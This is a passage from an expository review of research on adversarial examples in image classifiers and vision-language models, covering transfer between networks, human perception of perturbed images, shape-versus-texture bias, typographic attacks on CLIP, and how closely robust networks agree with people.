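Suppose two networks each represent three classes in two dimensions, with classes 1 and 2 in the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). In the first network, class 3 lies halfway between them, at (0.71, 0.71), and an attack from class 1 to class 2 doesn't change the inputs for class 3. In the second, class 3 lies at (0.71, −0.71), and the same attack strongly lowers those inputs. The attack's effect on class 3 differs only because the networks arrange the classes differently.

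PGD found perturbations close to the predicted ones, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the layer had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Transfer between networks with different seeds depended on whether the inputs were correlated. When all the inputs varied independently, each network arranged the classes differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When a common pattern determined which inputs occurred together, the networks arranged the classes similarly and 98% transferred.

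The 5% figure is a problem for Crawford's score. All these networks had learned the same task from the same kind of data, with over 95% accuracy, yet attacks on one rarely fooled another. The score would class most of those attacks as bugs, even though they come from how each network stores features that all of them use.

The evidence from real images is weaker. Stevinson and colleagues put a narrow layer before the output of vision transformers and used the output weights to predict how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For example, an attack that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. However, the network with the two-dimensional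 layer classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. Some correlation is also almost guaranteed, because any movement towards "car" in that layer changes the score of every class whose direction overlaps with it. The researchers claim that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

If they are right, giving a network more room should make it more robust even when the data stay the same, which the theory of non-robust features doesn't predict. The two explanations can also be combined. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) planted 30 strong and 70 weak features in a toy dataset, and adversarial training made the model discard exactly the 70 weak ones. But the strong features were 30 times as large, so the choice of data partly determined the result. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports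 that robust image classifiers seem to lose dimensions throughout their representation of a class, not just a few fragile features.

### Reading a single perturbation

When a perturbation makes a network classify a dog as a cat, the picture alone doesn't show which of these accounts applies. The best test of whether perturbations carry real evidence is to train a new network on them, but that takes thousands of images and only describes an attack's average output. A more practical test for a single image is to run it through several retrained copies of the network. If they also classify it as a cat, the cause is unlikely to be an accident in one network's weights. If they don't, the perturbation may be a bug, or it may reverse a feature that the copies happened not to learn or exploit an arrangement that they don't share.

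How often successful perturbations are bugs also depends on the budget. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, more than half were bugs at 1/255, and almost none were at 8/255. The smallest perturbation that works may therefore be the least informative about the data, even though it is often the most striking to show.

A pattern's effect can also depend on the picture it appears in. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied unaltered ImageNet photographs that an ordinary network got wrong and a robust one got right. Removing fine detail corrected the ordinary network's answer for 31.8% of them. This suggests that the detail had misled the network, although almost any change will correct some pictures chosen for being wrong. When the researchers moved the fine detail to a different photograph, the network gave that photograph the same wrong label in only 0.17% of cases.

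## People shown the same perturbed images

People still label an adversarial example correctly, but the perturbation might influence them. If the perturbation on a photograph of a dog contains patterns that occur in real photographs of cats, as the results with relabelled training sets suggest, people may respond slightly to those patterns and still see a dog. Researchers at Google tested this in two sets of experiments.

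### Cats and dogs for 63 milliseconds

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, relied on attacks transferring from networks to people, because nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain. They ran an iterative attack on ten ImageNet networks at once and kept only the images that fooled all ten. Each network had an extra first layer that blurred the picture more towards its edges, as the eye does, so that the attack could not rely on detail people would miss. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is enough for people to notice and twice the largest change in the 2016 print experiment.

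The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black and white noise. They then pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session. With so little time, people make mistakes even on clean pictures, which makes a small increase in errors easier to detect.

Any noise makes a picture harder to recognise, so the experiment needed a control with equally strong noise. For this control, Elsayed and colleagues turned each perturbation upside down before adding it to its picture, which preserves its size and texture but breaks its alignment with the object. The upright perturbations succeeded on 57% to 89% of the images when tested on two networks that the attack had not used, while the flipped ones succeeded on at most 1.5%.

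People also made more mistakes with the upright perturbations than with the flipped controls. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) republished the data with new experiments and put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in only 61 of 91 cases, counting each person once for each pair of classes.

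The extra mistakes could just mean that the upright perturbation hides important parts of the object. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues also had people choose between two wrong answers. A participant might see an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog", with a budget of 40, and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". Hiding parts of the aeroplane would not favour either answer, but participants chose the target class more than half the time in all three groups of pictures. The perturbation therefore added something that people, as well as classifiers, associated with the target class.

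The role of the time limit is less clear. Elsayed and colleagues suggested that feedback connections in the brain, which these networks lack, might protect people who have longer to look. But when Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat and dog test online with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was still 13.5% with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one, a gap within the range for brief viewing. They concede that perturbations this large may partly obscure the animal.

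### Two versions of one photograph

In their new experiments, Veerabadran and colleagues used budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 on the same scale and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like a named class. Both versions showed the same object, so recognising it did not help them choose.

The researchers attacked six networks together. They also used expectation over transformation, with random rotations, zooms and shifts, because participants would view the images on different screens from different distances. The last column gives the 95% interval for how far the share of choices in the predicted direction exceeded 50%, averaged over the four budgets.

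| The two versions | Participants | Excess over 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbed towards the picture's own class, and away from it | 389 | 3–5 points |
| Perturbed towards another class, and the same perturbation mirrored | 396 | 5–7 points |
| Perturbed towards another class, and towards a third class | 389 | 5–7 points |

Each design has a weakness that another avoids. A perturbation towards "cat" might merely sharpen a picture of a cat. A mirrored perturbation is equally strong, but people may notice it less. In a separate test, the unmirrored versions looked more distorted, although participants did not seem to base their choices on distortion.

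The design with two target classes is the most convincing. People saw the same pair of pictures with two different questions, and their answers changed with the question, so a general preference for the sharper or more distorted picture can't explain the result. But the questions are strange, and someone asked which of two omelettes looks more like a cat could interpret that in several ways.

### A bias in choices, not a new label

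At a budget of 2, participants in that experiment chose the predicted picture 52% of the time. If a person either notices something catlike or guesses, that rate means noticing something on 4% of trials. If the four budgets came up equally often, each person gave 24 answers at this one and chose the predicted picture about 12.5 times on average, compared with 12 by guessing alone. The researchers needed hundreds of people to detect this difference. A network that the attack had not used chose the predicted picture 85.3% of the time.

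When participants labeled single pictures, they made few errors even at a perturbation budget of 16. The perturbation can influence which of two nearly identical pictures people choose, but they still recognize what the picture shows, whereas the networks' labels change.

Forced choices can also exaggerate how much people and networks have in common. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2019) reports that people could predict the labels networks gave to many kinds of fooling image, including some that looked like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) attributes much of this agreement to educated guesses from superficial features such as colour. The agreement fell to near chance when the researchers controlled the choice of images and answer options. The paired photographs are less open to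 this objection because both show the same object and differ only in the perturbation.

The attack on six networks also tended to produce patterns that people might respond to, so the 52% result is weak evidence about ordinary attacks on a single network and no evidence about Nakkiran's non-transferable perturbations.

The design of the attacked network also affected people's choices. In another experiment, 396 people compared perturbations made against transformers with ones made against convolutional networks, at a perturbation budget of 16. They more often chose the transformer version as looking like the target class. The transformer perturbations contained more edges, and people's preference for an image rose slightly with the difference in edge strength.

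### A cat with the skin of an elephant

A small perturbation can reveal that a network responds to something people barely notice, but it doesn't show which of an object's visible properties the network normally relies on. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested which properties networks rely on with pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat covered in elephant skin. The test doesn't require gradients from the classifiers, so people and networks can label the same pictures.

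The researchers made 1,280 of these pictures with style transfer, a technique that repaints one image in the textures of another. People saw each one for 300 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories. In all, 97 people took part in the study's nine experiments. With $n_s$ for the number of answers that matched the shape and $n_t$ for those that matched the texture, the score is

$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s + n_t}$$

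People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and three other convolutional networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

The training images had a large influence on shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with that of a randomly chosen painting, and a ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%. A network has little need to learn outlines to classify ordinary ImageNet photographs. One that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels still reached 70% top-5 accuracy.

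These pictures are not adversarial examples, because "elephant" is not clearly the wrong label for a cat with elephant skin. But people can see both the shape and the texture, so a difference between people's answers and a network's reflects how much weight each gives to the two cues, not whether people can detect them.

### Doubts about the shape score

The score excludes answers that match neither object. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out that a network that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures therefore gets the same score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. When they let convolutional networks choose from all the ImageNet labels, the networks named the shape in 4% of the pictures and the texture in 21%.

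The textures were hard for people as well. Kim and colleagues asked 88 people to identify the cues and measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.73 for shapes but 0.29 for textures. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Fel and colleagues, 2025) describes another fault. Masking the background texture raises a network's shape score, although neither the network nor the object's shape has changed.

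Kim and colleagues built a replacement from shapes and textures that people recognise more consistently. A standard ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old pictures and 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 means no preference. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reached a similar conclusion by suppressing shape, texture or colour and measuring the effect. They found that convolutional networks relied mainly on local shape (the form of small parts of an object). But a network that can recognise shape and texture separately may still follow texture when the two conflict, so these tests narrow the 2018 claim without refuting it.

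Newer networks differ in how much they rely on shape or texture. On the replacement test, every version of OpenCLIP and DINOv2 (two families of large vision models) that Kim and colleagues tried relied more on shape. In *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard image encoders still relied mostly on texture when classifying small conflict pictures, while encoders trained with guidance from language shifted towards shape. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) reports that models that answer questions about pictures seem to use shape by default, but that the wording of the question can shift them towards texture.

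Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, tested recent open models on a related conflict, using images that combine the coarse structure of one object with the fine detail of another. People chose the coarse object 79.5% of the time. Gemma-4-12B chose it 44.1% of the time, Qwen3.5-9B 55.8% and InternVL3.5-8B 60.4%. The models gave fine detail more weight than people did, although a person's answer also depends on their distance from the screen.

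### An apple labelled "iPod"

An attacker can also fool a classifier by writing the wrong answer on a piece of paper. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* reports that CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, classified an apple as an iPod when the picture included a handwritten note that said "iPod". *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) credits the idea to Alec Radford, who had noticed that CLIP was learning to read.

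OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* traces the mistake to units in CLIP that respond to a concept in any form. One responds to both pictures of piggy banks and the characters "$$$", so adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

A word in thick ink is a robust feature, since changing it by a few grey levels can't turn it into another word. It also remains readable in a photograph. Writing is often good evidence, because the label on a jar usually names its contents. CLIP's mistake was to give a correctly read word too much weight. People also read the note on the apple, but they know that it doesn't make the apple a music player. A faint perturbation could not have exposed this mistake, because it can't add a legible word.

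Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *SCAM* with 1,162 photographs, each showing an object beside a sticky note with an unrelated word written on it. For the control, they covered the word with the note's own colour, leaving the note in place. Each model had to choose between the object and the written word.

| Model | Accuracy, blank note | Accuracy, misleading word |
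|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP (ViT-L/14, 336 pixels) | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B/16) | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| LLaVA 7B | 97.5% | 58.4% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

CLIP scored 33.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it usually chose the word. Across 99 models of the same general kind as CLIP, scores fell by an average of 26 points. With the misleading words, one architecture scored from 68.4% to 91.8%, depending on the images and captions it was trained on.

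Both LLaVA models in the table use the CLIP encoder from the first row, so a language model can correct some of the encoder's mistakes. Larger language models generally did better, but not always. LLaVA 13B scored 58.0%, about the same as the 7B version, and Gemma 3 12B scored only 52.0%.

Gavrikov and colleagues tested newer models on a harsher version, with a conflicting word written across the whole picture, and collected ten human answers per picture. People chose the object 67.5% of the time, compared with 93.4% for Gemma-4-12B, 88.0% for Qwen3.5-9B and 56.7% for InternVL3.5-8B. Within the Qwen3.5 family, the rate ranged from 29.4% to 96.5%.

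Some models thus chose the object more often than people did. The question was which option best described the image, and a large word is a reasonable answer, so the result doesn't mean that a third of the people mistook a word for an object. The models could also distinguish the text from the object. The four models in the main comparison chose the text at least 98.5% of the time when prompted for it, and the object at least 96.5% of the time when prompted for that.

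### Do robust networks agree with people?

Adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small changes that people also ignore, which might make its other judgements more like theirs. Some evidence supports this. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Golan and colleagues that used digits and small colour pictures. When an adversarially trained network and an ordinary one classified an image differently, people's judgements tended to match those of the adversarially trained network. In *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025), people found images generated from robust networks easier to recognise than images from standard ones, though the advantage shrank for images based on deeper layers.

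Broader comparisons give weaker evidence that robust networks resemble human vision. *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found only a weak average correlation between robustness and similarity to human vision, although a few of the similarity tests predicted robustness well. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), nine adversarially trained networks closely resembled one another but did not match activity in macaque visual cortex. Adversarial training also raised the shape score on the older images that set shape against texture, but Kim and colleagues found no significant change on the images designed to replace them.

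Reznik and colleagues made 1,008 pictures on which pairs of adversarially trained ImageNet networks disagreed. They used four networks and, for each pair, searched the inputs of an image generator for pictures that the two networks confidently assigned to different classes, such as "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two classes, and each picture received ten answers.

Each network agreed with people on 48.6% to 51.3% of the pictures made to target it, while the majority answer among the other participants matched a person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The average over the four networks had to be about 50%, however closely they matched people, because when two networks give opposite answers, a person must agree with exactly one of them. A single network could still have scored much higher. In a simulation, a network whose judgements matched people's scored at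 least 85.5%. The result therefore shows that none of the four was much closer to people than the others.

The better evidence comes from 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the pictures. On average, they agreed with an individual person 67.3% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. The more robust of these networks did not agree with people more often. But Reznik and colleagues did not test ordinary networks on these pictures, so the gap doesn't show whether adversarial training made the networks agree with people more or less.

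The four original networks agreed with people 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on pictures aimed at other networks. Agreement was roughly 15 to 20 points lower for each network on pictures aimed at it. No one in these experiments could aim a picture at a particular person. People may have weaknesses that pictures optimised against networks rarely expose, and the 52% in the paired-photograph experiment could underestimate how far an attack designed for human vision would shift their choices.
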